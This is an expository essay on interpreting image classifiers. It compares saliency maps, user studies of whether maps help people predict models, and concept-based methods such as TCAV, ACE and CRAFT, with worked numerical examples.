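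A contrastive map would probably have made Rudin's figure more informative, since evidence that counted equally for "husky" and "flute" would cancel out. But it would not distinguish model A from model B. If both models also have a second class with weights of zero, subtracting that class's map changes nothing, so the two models' maps stay identical. Elisha and colleagues' taxonomy specifies which scores a map compares, but each location still gets a single number. They describe a map as "highlighting fur texture", which might help to distinguish a husky from a Shih Tzu. The map highlights the pixels where the fur is, and the reader has to infer that the texture matters rather than the colour.

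The same limit applies to the four metrics that Elisha and colleagues propose. Each metric blacks out the highest-scoring pixels in steps of 10% of the image and measures how the probabilities of the relevant classes change. Blacking out a pixel removes all its properties at once, so a map of the scarf would score equally well for model A and model B. Elisha and colleagues excluded concept-based methods from their tests.

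Elisha and colleagues compared ten saliency methods on four networks. Iterated Integrated Attributions, which combines gradients from several layers, performed best overall. Three of the paper's four authors had helped develop it. On an older contrastive metric, it ranked only third among the methods for convolutional networks. The researchers take this as a sign that the older metric is faulty, partly because the method's maps look focused and contrastive. That reasoning is somewhat circular. Their argument for stating the question before judging a map is much stronger than their ranking of the methods.

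### When location is enough

The argument so far applies only when the competing properties are in the same place, because a map can separate properties that are in different places. Suppose a photograph has a plain red patch at the top left and a grey striped patch at the bottom right. Model A's map highlights the top left and model B's the bottom right, so a viewer can tell which model would respond to repainting the red patch.

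Many of the faults people worry about involve something in a distinct part of the image, such as a photographer's watermark, a border, or a label in the corner. Rudin describes a network for reading chest X-rays, studied by Zech and colleagues, that was picking up on the word "portable" in the images. The word identifies the type of X-ray equipment, not anything about the patient. Rudin, a critic of saliency maps, concedes that the problem would never have gone unnoticed with an interpretable model, "or even an explainable model". A map that highlighted the label would give a hospital enough reason to distrust the network, because that part of the image contains no medical evidence. The map would not show whether the network had learned the word itself or reacted to any bright lettering, but the hospital would not need to know that.

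So a map can show whether a network relies on a region it should ignore, if the map is accurate and the viewer recognises the region as suspicious. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested how well explanations work when the viewer doesn't know what to look for. They added chosen artifacts to training data to produce models that verifiably relied on them. The explanations they tested were ineffective at revealing artifacts the user didn't already know about, especially ones that are hard to see, such as a blurred background.

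The blur shows why location may not be enough. A perfectly accurate map would highlight the background, where the blur is, but a viewer is likely to think of the things in the background, such as grass or snow, and not of how sharp they are. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues also found that attribution methods sometimes suggested a model depended on an artifact when it did not. Concept methods and methods that rank training examples by their influence also failed in the study.

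### More maps and edited images

A defender of saliency maps could say that using many photographs instead of one narrows down which feature a model uses. For example, a photograph of a plain red scarf would produce a highlighted region for model A and a blank map for model B. That difference would be enough to tell which feature each model uses.

For a linear head, many maps together could determine every weight, but only for someone who also has the channel values at each position. Each position gives one equation, so six photographs with 196 positions each give 1,176 equations, which could be enough for 1,024 unknown weights. The maps don't contain the channel values, and anyone with access to those can usually read the weights directly. A viewer who has only the photographs and the maps can distinguish two features only if some photographs show one without the other. If every red scarf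 in the collection is also striped, more maps from that collection won't show whether the model used the color or the stripes.

Editing the images avoids this problem because the editor can change one property at a time, but one edit may not be enough. The table gives the logits of four models: A, B, one that adds the two channels, and one that multiplies them. Each model applies its formula at every position and averages the results.

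| Formula at each position | Red and striped | Striped only | Red only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: 2 × red | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Model B: 2 × striped | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Sum: red + striped | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Product: 2 × red × striped | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

All four models give the original scarf a logit of 0.5, and covering the scarf lowers it to 0 in all four. Removing only the red separates model A from model B, but not from the model that needs both properties. Combining that result with the result of a second edit, which removes only the stripes, separates all four.

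The logits of the edited images show whether the model used the scarf's red color or its stripes, but the saliency map only suggested where to edit. The person doing the editing chose to test those two properties and could easily have missed a third, such as the scarf's fringe. Editing a real photograph may also change more than the intended property.

### When the location has a name

In tabular data, each input is a named variable. A saliency score for "age" therefore shows which property mattered as well as where it was, but not how the model used it.

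Rudin reproduces two models that show how much this can matter, both simple enough to check by hand. The first is a list of rules that predicts whether a person will be arrested within two years. It predicts an arrest for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. For everyone else it predicts no arrest. The second is a points system that estimates the risk of arrest within three years of release. It adds a point if the person is 18 to 24, subtracts one if they are 40 or over, and adds points for prior arrests.

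Age matters in both models, so a list of important variables would include it for each. But the rule list uses age together with sex. It predicts arrest for a 19-year-old man with no prior offences and no arrest for a 30-year-old man with the same record, while for a woman with that record it predicts no arrest at either age. The points system doesn't use sex at all. Being 19 instead of 30 adds one point for anyone, which raises the estimated risk from 26.9% to 50.0% for a person who would otherwise have zero points, and from 73.1% to 88.1% for a person who would otherwise have two. "Age was important" is true in all these cases except the woman's under the rule list, so it doesn't distinguish the other cases from one another.

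### Scores for scales instead of pixels

Images don't come with named variables, but they can be described in terms other than pixels. A wavelet transform represents an image as a set of components, each with a position, a scale and usually a direction. Coarse components describe broad shapes, and fine ones describe small details and textures. The image can be rebuilt exactly from these components.

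*Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision by Generalizing Attribution* (2023) used this idea to measure importance by masking parts of the wavelet transform instead of patches of the image. It gives the same reason as Rudin: highlighting an area of pixels provides no information on what the model sees there. Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2024), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, use gradients instead. If z is the list of wavelet components and W⁻¹ is the step that rebuilds the image from them, the score of each component is

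|∂f_c(W⁻¹(z)) / ∂z|

This is the ordinary gradient map with wavelet components in place of pixels, so each location gets several scores, one for each scale and direction.

An image with two pixels, a and b, shows what this can add. Suppose one model outputs the total brightness, a + b, and another outputs the contrast, a − b. Their gradients are (1, 1) and (1, −1), so a saliency map that keeps only the absolute values of the gradient is (1, 1) for both models. The same image can be described by the average of its pixels, m = (a + b)/2, and half their difference, d = (a − b)/2, which is the simplest wavelet transform apart from a scaling factor. The outputs are then 2m and 2d, so the saliency map over m and d is (2, 0) for the brightness model and (0, 2) for the contrast model.

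A pixel map that kept the signs would have separated these models too. The wavelet gradient is the pixel gradient in different coordinates, so it contains no extra information about the model. But it groups the information by scale, which is much easier to read than a pattern of plus and minus signs over thousands of pixels.

In a photograph of an elephant, Kasmi and colleagues found that the trunk and ears matter at several scales: as fine texture, as contours of intermediate size and as coarse edges. They also averaged the importance of each scale over 1,000 ImageNet images for several versions of a ResNet. The ordinary version relied more on fine scales than the versions with adversarial training, in which a network learns from images altered to make it misclassify them. This agrees with earlier work that filtered frequencies out of the images, which gives the method some independent support.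 It would be hard to get such a general result about a network by averaging pixel maps, because objects are in different places in different photographs.

Kasmi and colleagues claim that their method captures both the "where" and the "what" of a decision, and it does supply part of the "what". The scarf's red color is mostly a coarse property and its stripes are a finer one, so we could probably use wavelet scores to distinguish model A from model B. But the scores describe structure in the input, not the properties that the encoder represents, and the choice of wavelet affects which structures stand out. Different properties can also have the same scale. In the face that the age network classified as over 60, both eyelashes and wrinkles near the eyes would appear as important fine detail.

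## What people learn from saliency maps

A viewer who sees an animal's flank highlighted in a saliency map might infer that the network used the stripes there. If people could do this reliably, it would matter less that the map doesn't show which feature the network used. Researchers usually test whether people can do this by asking them to predict a network's output for new images. Someone who has learned which features the network uses should predict better than someone who has only seen its past outputs.

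### Naming features

In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues asked 64 people with a technical background to predict whether a network would detect a cat in seven photographs and a horse in another seven. For each photograph, participants saw 12 similar examples with the network's answers. Half of them also saw LRP maps of the examples, but nobody saw a map of the photograph they were asked about.

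With maps, participants predicted 60.7% of the outputs correctly, against 55.1% without them (p = 0.045, just under the usual threshold for statistical significance). Both figures are below the 71% that anyone would have scored by always answering "yes", since the network reported a cat or horse in 10 of the 14 photographs. Participants seem to have overestimated the network. They expected it to be right in 67.3% of cases, but the researchers had chosen photographs on which it was right only 42.9% of the time.

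The maps had a much larger effect on the features participants named. Features that a map could highlight, such as ears, legs or fur, made up 83.9% of those named by participants with maps and 54.6% of those named by participants without. For horses, people without maps more often mentioned colour and background, which fits the study's warning that maps can distract people from attributes the maps don't highlight. But nobody knew which features the network had used, so the study cannot show that the maps made these guesses more accurate. An answer such as "legs" also identifies a part of the horse without specifying which property of that part the network used.

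### When maps helped people predict a model

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, ran a larger experiment with 1,150 paid online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk. In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's answers and then predicted its answers for seven new images. While studying, most groups saw maps from one of six saliency methods, one group saw no maps, and another saw maps of whatever stood out visually, computed without using the network. Nobody saw a map during the tests, so the maps could not give away the answers.

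The experiment used three pairs of classes:

- Huskies and wolves. The network had learned to rely on the background, such as snow or grass. It was wrong about half of the images shown, so knowing the animals was no help.
- Leaves from two plant families. Their overall shape does not distinguish them, so participants had to notice details such as veins and edges.
- Kit foxes and red foxes from ImageNet, which the network often confused. Again, half of its answers were wrong.

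The table shows each group's accuracy divided by the accuracy of the group without maps. SmoothGrad averages the gradient maps of several noisy copies of an image, and occlusion, Zeiler and Fergus's method, covers parts of the image.

| Maps shown while studying | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
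| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Computed without the network | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad helped significantly with huskies and wolves. In the last test, people who had studied Grad-CAM maps correctly predicted 84.1% of the answers, compared with 62.9% for people without maps. The gradient, SmoothGrad and integrated gradients helped significantly with leaves. No method helped with foxes.

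The husky result makes sense because the snow and the animal are in different places, so location is enough to tell them apart. With two similar animals, the useful evidence may be in the same place for both. In an example from Colin and colleagues, a map can show that the ears mattered, but not whether the network used their pointed tips or broad base.

They compared this explanation with two others: that the fox maps were less faithful, and that the maps were too complicated. The maps helped less when the highlighted regions of the two classes looked more alike, according to an automated measure of visual similarity. This correlation was strong, and similarity was high for every method on the foxes. Faithfulness, measured with a pixel-removal test, did not explain the failure, and across the experiment the more faithful methods were, if anything, slightly less useful. Complexity, estimated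 from how well each map compressed as an image file, did not explain the failure either, although simpler maps were more useful for huskies and wolves.

This evidence is suggestive, but it comes from only three pairs of classes, which also differ in other ways. People can learn the rule "snow means wolf" from 15 examples, but the network's mistakes on foxes may not follow any rule that simple. Fel, who worked on the experiment, also considers whether the problem lies in the networks, which may need to reason more like people before anyone can understand them.

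In *CRAFT*, Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022) tested whether supplying the missing content helps. They used the same benchmark and a method that shows which concepts mattered and where they were. The method significantly improved people's predictions in two of the three scenarios. This supports Colin and colleagues' explanation that missing content is the problem, but the participants also received more material overall, and several researchers worked on both papers.

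### Telling correct predictions from wrong ones

People may also want an explanation to help them decide whether to believe a prediction. *HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) tested whether explanations do help, in 19 studies with 50 participants each. It compared heatmaps from Grad-CAM and BagNet with prototype explanations from ProtoPNet and ProtoTree. BagNet is a classifier that adds up evidence from small patches of an image. ProtoPNet and ProtoTree match parts of an image with patches of training images. A matched patch at least gives the viewer an example of the feature the network detected.

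In one task, participants saw a single prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In another, they saw explanations for four possible classes and picked the correct class, where guessing would give 25%. Kim and colleagues hid the names of the classes so that participants had to use the explanations. These are the results for photographs of birds:

| Method | Correct predictions believed | Wrong predictions believed | Correct class picked when the network was right |
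|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 72.4% | 67.2% | 71.2% |
| BagNet | 75.6% | 57.6% | 45.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 73.2% | 53.6% | 54.5% |
| ProtoTree | 66.0% | 62.8% | 33.8% |

With all four methods, participants believed most of the network's wrong predictions. When the network was wrong, people using Grad-CAM picked the correct class 26.4% of the time, close to chance.

BagNet is a good test of Rudin's complaint that maps for different classes can look alike. It always predicts the class with the most evidence in its heatmap, so participants could identify its prediction by finding the reddest of four maps. They identified it correctly 50.4% of the time when BagNet was right and 30.0% when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues conclude that the maps for the leading classes look similar to the human eye.

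The prototypes also didn't reliably show people what the network had recognised. Participants rated how similar each part of the image looked to its matching prototype, and their ratings barely correlated (0.06) with ProtoTree's own similarity scores. For ProtoPNet, Kim and colleagues found no significant correlation.

The results are a poor basis for ranking the four methods, because Kim and colleagues had to simplify the prototype explanations. For example, participants made only the last two decisions in ProtoTree's tree and didn't see ProtoPNet's similarity scores. *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objects to hiding those scores and argues that people's fine-grained ratings of vague concepts are unreliable. People can also know which feature the network used and still miss its mistake. If a network mistakes one bird for another because both have a red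 head, an accurate explanation of the mistake may look convincing.

### A black border

Achtibat and colleagues trained two classifiers, one of which learned to rely on a thick black border around the image, so they knew the feature in advance. Participants saw explanations for images with this border and decided whether it had affected the prediction. There were five groups of 25 people from Mechanical Turk, and each group saw explanations from a different method. One group saw concept-conditional explanations, which give separate heatmaps and example images for individual channels.

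| Explanation | Border mattered, and participants said so | Border did not matter, and participants said so |
|---|---|---|
| Concept-conditional | 89.1% ± 2.4 | 72.6% ± 3.4 |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% ± 3.3 | 52.6% ± 3.8 |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% ± 3.8 | 49.7% ± 3.8 |

Guessing would give 50% in both columns. The concept-conditional group was significantly more accurate than every other group, including those that used LRP and SHAP, a method based on Shapley values. But it still wrongly said the border mattered in 27.4% of the cases where it had no effect.

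People who used integrated gradients were the most confident, at about 77%, although they did little better than guessing. The concept-conditional group was about 76% confident. Participants rated integrated gradients and LRP as the clearest and concept-conditional explanations as the least clear. Achtibat and colleagues think the amount of information may have overwhelmed some people.

Achtibat and colleagues caution that participants may have differed in their technical training and knowledge of the subject, and that knowing in advance which artifact to look for may have affected the results. In Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues' study, users had no such advance knowledge, and explanations were ineffective. Achtibat and colleagues also warn that Mechanical Turk workers may have spent hours on other studies beforehand, which can lower their performance. The researchers chose groups of 25 so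 that the differences in accuracy would be statistically significant. If they settled on that number after seeing some of the answers, the differences are less certain than they look.

The study is weaker evidence about missing content than the large differences suggest. A border occupies a distinct part of the image, so an accurate location map should have been enough. Integrated gradients may have failed simply because a black border always scores zero against a black baseline. The concept-conditional group had both several heatmaps and a set of example images, so it isn't clear which helped.

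### Why people fail these tests

A participant can fail because the map marks the wrong location, because it leaves out the feature, or because the task is hard even for someone who knows the feature. Few studies can separate these causes. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) came closer in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* by controlling how accurate the map was.

The researchers generated irregular curves, each with one important spot, and simulated an AI that answered "A" if there was a peak at that spot and "B" if there was a valley. Other peaks and valleys of similar size appeared at random, so the 200 participants needed a heatmap to find the right spot. The highlighted region overlapped with the correct one by 100%, 85%, 70% or 55%, depending on the participant's group. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback and then predicted the AI's answers for 20 more, again with heatmaps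 but without feedback.

| Overlap with the correct region | Average accuracy | Participants who named the right feature |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% | 14 of 51 |
| 85% | 62.5% | 17 of 51 |
| 70% | 54.4% | 4 of 50 |
| 55% | 52.5% | 2 of 48 |

Guessing would give 50%, so people learned very little from the two least accurate kinds of map. Differences in study design may explain why this seems to conflict with Colin and colleagues' finding that faithfulness did not predict usefulness. Colin and colleagues compared real saliency methods, whose maps also differ in appearance and complexity, while Baer and colleagues kept the appearance the same and changed only the location. Baer and colleagues' maps may also have differed more in accuracy than maps from real methods do.

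The fully correct maps showed where the important feature was but not whether it was a peak or a valley. Participants could see that in the curve itself, yet only 14 of the 51 people given these maps described the feature correctly. Some of this group predicted very well, while others stayed near 50% accuracy. Across the study, some people who predicted accurately described the wrong pattern, so a good prediction score doesn't guarantee that someone understood the rule.

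This is fairly direct evidence that many people do not work out the missing "what" even when the map is right about the "where". It doesn't show how much the omission hurt their performance, because no group learned the rule from the explanation. The random part of a curve could also partly hide the peak or valley, so even someone who knew the rule might have made mistakes.

Location may be more useful when it comes with a name, as in tabular data, but a name is not enough by itself. In *Evaluating Explainable AI*, Hase and Bansal (2020) tested LIME, which approximates a model near one input with a simple weighted sum, and other methods on 32 undergraduates. LIME improved the students' predictions of a model's output by 11.3 percentage points when the model estimated income from named variables. The improvement was only 1.0 point, and not significant, when the model classified film reviews,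 although words are just as easy to identify as named variables.

### What newer studies measure

Hase and Bansal also found that people's ratings of an explanation did not predict how much it helped them. Researchers still use such ratings. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether each map contained enough information to understand the model's decision and whether they trusted the classification. In the border study, the clearest explanations were among the less useful ones, so high ratings of this kind are weak evidence of what people have learned.

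Other recent studies also set objective tasks, but theirs test whether people can read an explanation. Participants in *MorphoSHAP* (2026) identified an object from a heatmap and a masked version of the image. In *Disentangling Hallucinations* (2026), 200 people said which object in an image a heatmap pointed to, and in *ConEx* (2026), 58 people matched a highlighted concept with one of five candidates. Someone could do well on all of these tasks without knowing which property the network used.

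*VisionLogic* (2025) keeps the older design, in which people study explanations and then predict the model's answers from the images alone, while a control group never sees an explanation. Such studies are hard to run on a large scale, so some researchers now use language models instead of people. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) reports that these language models can bypass the explanations, so their correct predictions do not necessarily show that the explanations helped.

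## Concept methods: explaining a representation space

Models A and B gave the same saliency map for the red striped scarf, although model A used only the red and model B only the stripes. Concept methods can tell such models apart because they score directions in a representation space, not locations in an image. With some of these methods, a person chooses a concept, such as "striped", and looks for the matching direction. With others, the method finds the directions first, and people then work out what each one means.

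### Testing a concept that a person has chosen

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV). (Been Kim, the first author, is not the Kim who led the HIVE study.) The survey *Concept-Based Explanations in Computer Vision* (Lee, Mikriukov and colleagues, 2024) describes linear models like those used in TCAV as the basis for essentially all later methods that look for predefined concepts in a trained network.

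An analyst who wants to know whether a network's "zebra" logit depends on stripes takes six steps:

1. Collect images of striped things and a set of random images. For some concepts, Kim and colleagues needed only 30 pictures.
2. Choose a layer and record the activations that both sets of images produce there.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two groups of activations. Its boundary is a flat surface.
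4. Take the vector v of length 1 that is perpendicular to this boundary and points towards the striped side. This is the concept activation vector.
5. For each zebra photograph x, calculate how fast the zebra logit rises as the activations move in the direction of v.
6. Count the share of zebra photographs for which it rises.

If g is the part of the network up to the chosen layer and h_k is the rest of it, ending in the logit for class k, steps 5 and 6 are

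S(x) = ∇h_k(g(x)) · v, and TCAV score = (number of images of class k with S(x) > 0) / (number of images of class k)

The pooled vector is a convenient layer for models A and B. Suppose the pictures of red things give the concept vector (1, 0). The gradient of model A's logit is (2, 0), so S(x) = 2·1 + 0·0 = 2 for every image. Model B's gradient is (0, 2), so S(x) = 0. The TCAV score for "red" is therefore 1 for model A and 0 for model B, which distinguishes the two models where the saliency map could not.

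Neither score depends on where the scarf is. A photograph with a plain red patch at the top left and a grey striped patch at the bottom right has the same pooled vector, (0.25, 0.25), as the photograph of the red striped scarf. Lee and colleagues mention the similar problem that an image can contain the concepts "fluffy" and "ear" without containing a fluffy ear. If the chosen layer still has a grid of positions, Kim and colleagues flatten the grid into one vector. The concept vector then has separate entries for each position, but the result is still one number for the whole image.

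A TCAV score also doesn't show whether the concept is present. Model A has S(x) = 2 for a photograph with no red in it, because the gradient of a linear head is the same everywhere. Like a gradient map, S(x) measures sensitivity, not contribution. The score also depends only on the sign of S(x), so a weight of 0.002 on red would give the same score as a weight of 2. For a linear head, every TCAV score is either 0 or 1. Kim and colleagues point out that an analyst could use the size of S(x) instead of only its sign.

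Any set of images, even a random one, gives some vector. To filter out meaningless vectors, Kim and colleagues typically train the classifier 500 times against different random images and keep a concept only if its scores differ significantly from 0.5. In one network, this test removed "dotted", which had a high score for zebras at one layer. The concepts that passed included red for fire engines, arms for dumbbells and "female" for aprons. In a network that grades eye disease, a sign of more advanced disease had a fairly high score for the mild grade, and the network did often mistake mild cases for moderate ones.

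Kim and colleagues also tested TCAV on a task where they had a good idea of the right answer. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions that were wrong to varying degrees, then removed the captions to see how much each network depended on them. For cabs and cucumbers, the TCAV scores closely matched the results. When 50 people looked at saliency maps from two of these networks, they identified whether the picture or the caption was more important only 52% of the time, which is close to guessing. The participants didn't see TCAV scores, so the experiment doesn't show that people would do better with them.

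### The same concept can have different vectors

The scarf example assumed that the pictures of red things gave the vector (1, 0), but other pictures could give a different one. Suppose that in one collection every red object is striped and the random images show neither property. The pooled activations are (1, 1) for the red images and (0, 0) for the others, so the concept vector is (0.71, 0.71). In a second collection, the red objects are plain and the other objects are striped, so the activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the concept vector is (0.71, −0.71).

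Each vector perfectly identifies the red images in its own collection, yet the two vectors are perpendicular. For model B, which ignores red, S(x) is 2·0.71 = 1.42 with the first vector and −1.42 with the second. Its TCAV score for "red" is therefore 1 with the first collection and 0 with the second. The significance test wouldn't reveal the problem, because every new batch of images from the same source would have the same pattern.

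Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, found that these explanations depend heavily on the probe dataset, the collection of images with labelled concepts used to produce them. They explained one network, a classifier of scenes such as bedrooms and cornfields, with two probe datasets, ADE20k and Pascal. For each of 32 concepts, they computed one TCAV vector from each dataset. On their own datasets, the vectors ranked an image with the concept above one without it an average of 92.0% of the time for ADE20k and 88.1% for Pascal. But the cosine similarity between the two vectors for the same concept, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction and 0 for perpendicular ones, averaged only 0.078 in the paper's text and 0.087 in its table.

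Other concept methods had the same problem. NetDissect labels single neurons by comparing where they respond with where labelled objects appear. Of 123 neurons, 60 got very different labels with ADE20k and Pascal; one was labelled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Another, simple method predicts the network's output from the objects in the image. It explained "hockey arena" by grandstand, goal, ice rink and scoreboard with ADE20k, but by plaything and road with Pascal.

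Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend probe images that resemble the network's training images. This should remove some odd explanations, such as the one that uses "road" to explain "hockey arena". It wouldn't help separate "red" from "striped" if red things are always striped in the training images too.

Ramaswamy and colleagues also found that the concepts in an explanation are often harder to learn than the class they explain. For example, one explanation of "bathroom" used toilet, shower, countertop, bathtub and screen door, and all five were harder to recognise from a network's features than "bathroom". If a network represents bathtubs poorly, it probably doesn't identify bathrooms by recognising bathtubs first. But the evidence is indirect, because they measured this with the features of a different network, trained on ImageNet.

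A network may also represent a concept without giving it a single direction. In *Concept Activation Regions*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2022) use the example of a network that distinguishes tigers, zebras, lions and cows. In two dimensions, the tigers could be near (1, 1), the zebras near (−1, −1), the lions near (1, −1) and the cows near (−1, 1). A straight line can separate any one species from the other three, but none can separate the striped animals from the unstriped ones. Crabbé and van der Schaar therefore represent a concept as a region with a curved boundary instead of a flat one. On new examples, these regions identified concepts substantially more accurately than TCAV's linear classifiers, especially in later layers. This is fairly good evidence that the linear representation hypothesis doesn't hold for every concept a person might choose.

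Their other comparison is less convincing. The share of a class's images that fall in the region correlated well with the share in which people had marked the concept, at 0.86 for photographs of birds. The correlation for TCAV scores was only 0.52. But the human labels record whether a concept is present, while TCAV measures whether it affects the output, and a concept can be present without affecting it. The region score doesn't use the head, so models A and B, which share an encoder, would have the same score for "red".

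### Finding concepts without labels

TCAV can only test concepts that somebody has thought of. In *Towards Automatic Concept-based Explanations*, Ghorbani, Zou and colleagues (2019) proposed ACE, which finds candidate concepts automatically. They cut 50 images of a class into segments at three resolutions, so that some segments show textures and others show parts or whole objects. They enlarged each segment to Inception-V3's input size and recorded the activations it produced at a late layer. Then they grouped segments with similar activations into clusters, removed outliers and computed a TCAV score for each cluster.

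For "police van", the important clusters included tyres and the police logo, while the asphalt under the van was unimportant. For "basketball", the players' jerseys were more important than the ball. Ghorbani and colleagues inspected 50 training images of basketball and found a jersey in 48 of them. An analyst choosing the concepts might never have tested jerseys.

ACE assigns each segment to one cluster, although a segment could show several concepts. CRAFT, the method that Fel and colleagues tested with people, allows mixtures. It uses non-negative matrix factorisation, which approximates a table of numbers as the product of two smaller tables with no negative entries. Fel and colleagues take random crops of images that the network assigns to a class and record the pooled activations in a table A, with one row per crop and one column per channel. They then solve

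(U, W) = argmin over U ≥ 0, W ≥ 0 of ½·‖A − U·Wᵀ‖²

where the double bars with the exponent stand for the sum of the squared entries. Each column of W is a concept vector, and each row of U gives the strengths of the concepts in one crop. The number of concepts is much smaller than the number of crops or channels.

Suppose a layer has three channels and three crops have the activations (2, 2, 0), (0, 0, 3) and (1, 1, 3). Two concept vectors, (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), are enough to rebuild the activations of all three crops exactly.

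| Crop | Activations | Strength of concept (1, 1, 0) | Strength of concept (0, 0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (2, 2, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 3) | 0 | 3 |
| 3 | (1, 1, 3) | 1 | 3 |

The third crop contains both concepts. Since neither strengths nor concept vectors can be negative, concepts cannot cancel each other out. To analyse a new image, Fel and colleagues keep W fixed and solve for the strengths that best rebuild the image's activations.

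Different concepts can merge in a network's late layers, so a concept may look like a jumble. In that case, Fel and colleagues take the 10% of crops where the concept is strongest and repeat the factorisation at an earlier layer to split it into sub-concepts.

CRAFT measures a concept's importance with a Sobol index, which is the share of the variation in the output that involves the concept when the strengths of all the concepts vary. The index has no sign, so it can't be used to tell whether a concept counts for or against the class. It also can't be multiplied by the concept's strength to get a contribution in logit points, the way a weight in a linear head can. CRAFT can also produce a heatmap for each concept, and a later section covers such maps.

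Sparse autoencoders, a third approach, are small networks that learn to approximate a representation with a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The first part computes a strength for every direction and sets all but a few of the strengths to zero. The second part multiplies the remaining directions by their strengths and adds them up. Training adjusts both parts to make the sum as close as possible to the original representation. The same dictionary is usually used for all classes, whereas ACE and CRAFT find separate concepts for each class.

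In his thesis, Fel argues that the extraction step of all such methods is a form of dictionary learning. The methods differ mainly in the mixtures they allow. Clustering assigns each item to a single concept with a strength of 1, factorisation allows any non-negative mixture of concepts, and a sparse autoencoder allows a mixture of only a few. Fel also argues that the step that estimates importance is a form of attribution, like a saliency map with concepts in place of pixels. Concept methods can therefore share the known weaknesses of attribution methods, such as noisy gradients.

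### From a direction to a name

ACE, CRAFT and sparse autoencoders find directions or clusters that people still have to name, usually by looking at the image crops in which a concept is strongest. In one example from Fel and colleagues, a network classified a photograph of an astronaut on the Moon as a "shovel". The two most influential concepts seemed to be dirt and ski pants, which people often wear when they shovel snow. This suggests that the network mistook the spacesuit for ski pants. That explains the error much better than a heatmap of the astronaut does, but "ski pants" is the researchers' interpretation of a set of crops. The crops may have had something else in common, such as padded fabric.

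Ghorbani and colleagues tested how well people agree on such readings. Thirty people tried to pick the odd one out of six images. They succeeded 99% of the time when the other five came from one of ACE's clusters and 97% of the time when those five came from a hand-labelled concept, so the clusters are coherent. When participants described a cluster in one word, 56% on average used the most common word or a synonym, and 77% of the answers were among the two most common words. For one cluster, 19 people wrote "human" or "person" and 8 wrote "face" or "head".

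People can also agree on the wrong name for a concept. If the zebra classifier's stripes channel responded to any black-and-white contrast, the crops of zebra photographs that activated it most would still show striped flanks, and nearly everyone would call the concept "stripes". A crop of a Dalmatian would reveal the mistake, but ACE and CRAFT take their examples from one class at a time.

Choosing the examples in advance, as with TCAV, doesn't guarantee that a concept's name fits its vector. Kim and colleagues ranked pictures of stripes by their similarity to a concept vector for "CEO", and the top three were pinstripes. The vector probably encoded the suits and ties in the pictures of CEOs.

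### Do the concepts account for the output?

Even a well-named concept may have little to do with the prediction. Researchers often check this by adding or removing concepts. When Ghorbani and colleagues kept only the segments for a class's five most important concepts, the network recovered about 80% of its original accuracy. Removing those segments made it misclassify over 80% of the images it had classified correctly.

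Kumar and Ahuja (2025), in *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, consider concept-removal tests unreliable. Replacing a concept with grey pixels or zeros may not fully remove it, and may disturb other concepts. The edited input may also be unlike anything in the training data, which is a familiar objection to pixel-removal tests of saliency maps. Kumar and Ahuja propose calculating the network's output from the explanation and comparing the result with the real output.

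Their calculation, called a surrogate, is as simple as a linear head:

ŷ_i = Σ_k α_ik · p_ik

Here p_ik is the strength of class i's concept k in the image, α_ik is the importance the method gives that concept, and ŷ_i is the resulting estimate of class i's logit. If the importances are the head's own weights, as they could be in the zebra example, this is the same sum that gave the logit of 4. Kumar and Ahuja argue that the surrogate should be simple because it stands for the mental arithmetic of a person trying to get from the explanation to the prediction.

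They measure two errors over all classes. The first is the average absolute difference between the real and estimated logits. For the second, they convert both sets of logits into probabilities and take half the sum of the absolute differences, which gives a number from 0 to 1. If the real probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the estimated ones are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the error is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.2, so a fifth of the probability is on the wrong class.

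### Checking the measure with random explanations

Nobody knows the true faithfulness of a real explanation, so Kumar and Ahuja first tested their measure, SURF, on three artificial ones. The "perfect" explanation copied the network's linear head. It had one concept vector per class, which pointed in the same direction as that class's weight vector and had an importance equal to the weight vector's length. The second explanation kept these concept vectors but had random importances, and in the third, both were random. A good measure should give zero error for the first explanation and large errors for the other two.

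They ran the same check on measures from two earlier concept methods, ICE and ConceptSHAP. The table shows the error in probabilities.

| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random importances | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |
| ICE's measure | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| ConceptSHAP's measure | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |

ICE's measure rebuilds the network's representation from the concept strengths, then applies the network's head to the result. This calculation doesn't use the importances, so an explanation with random importances can get a perfect score, even though it would mislead a reader about which concepts mattered.

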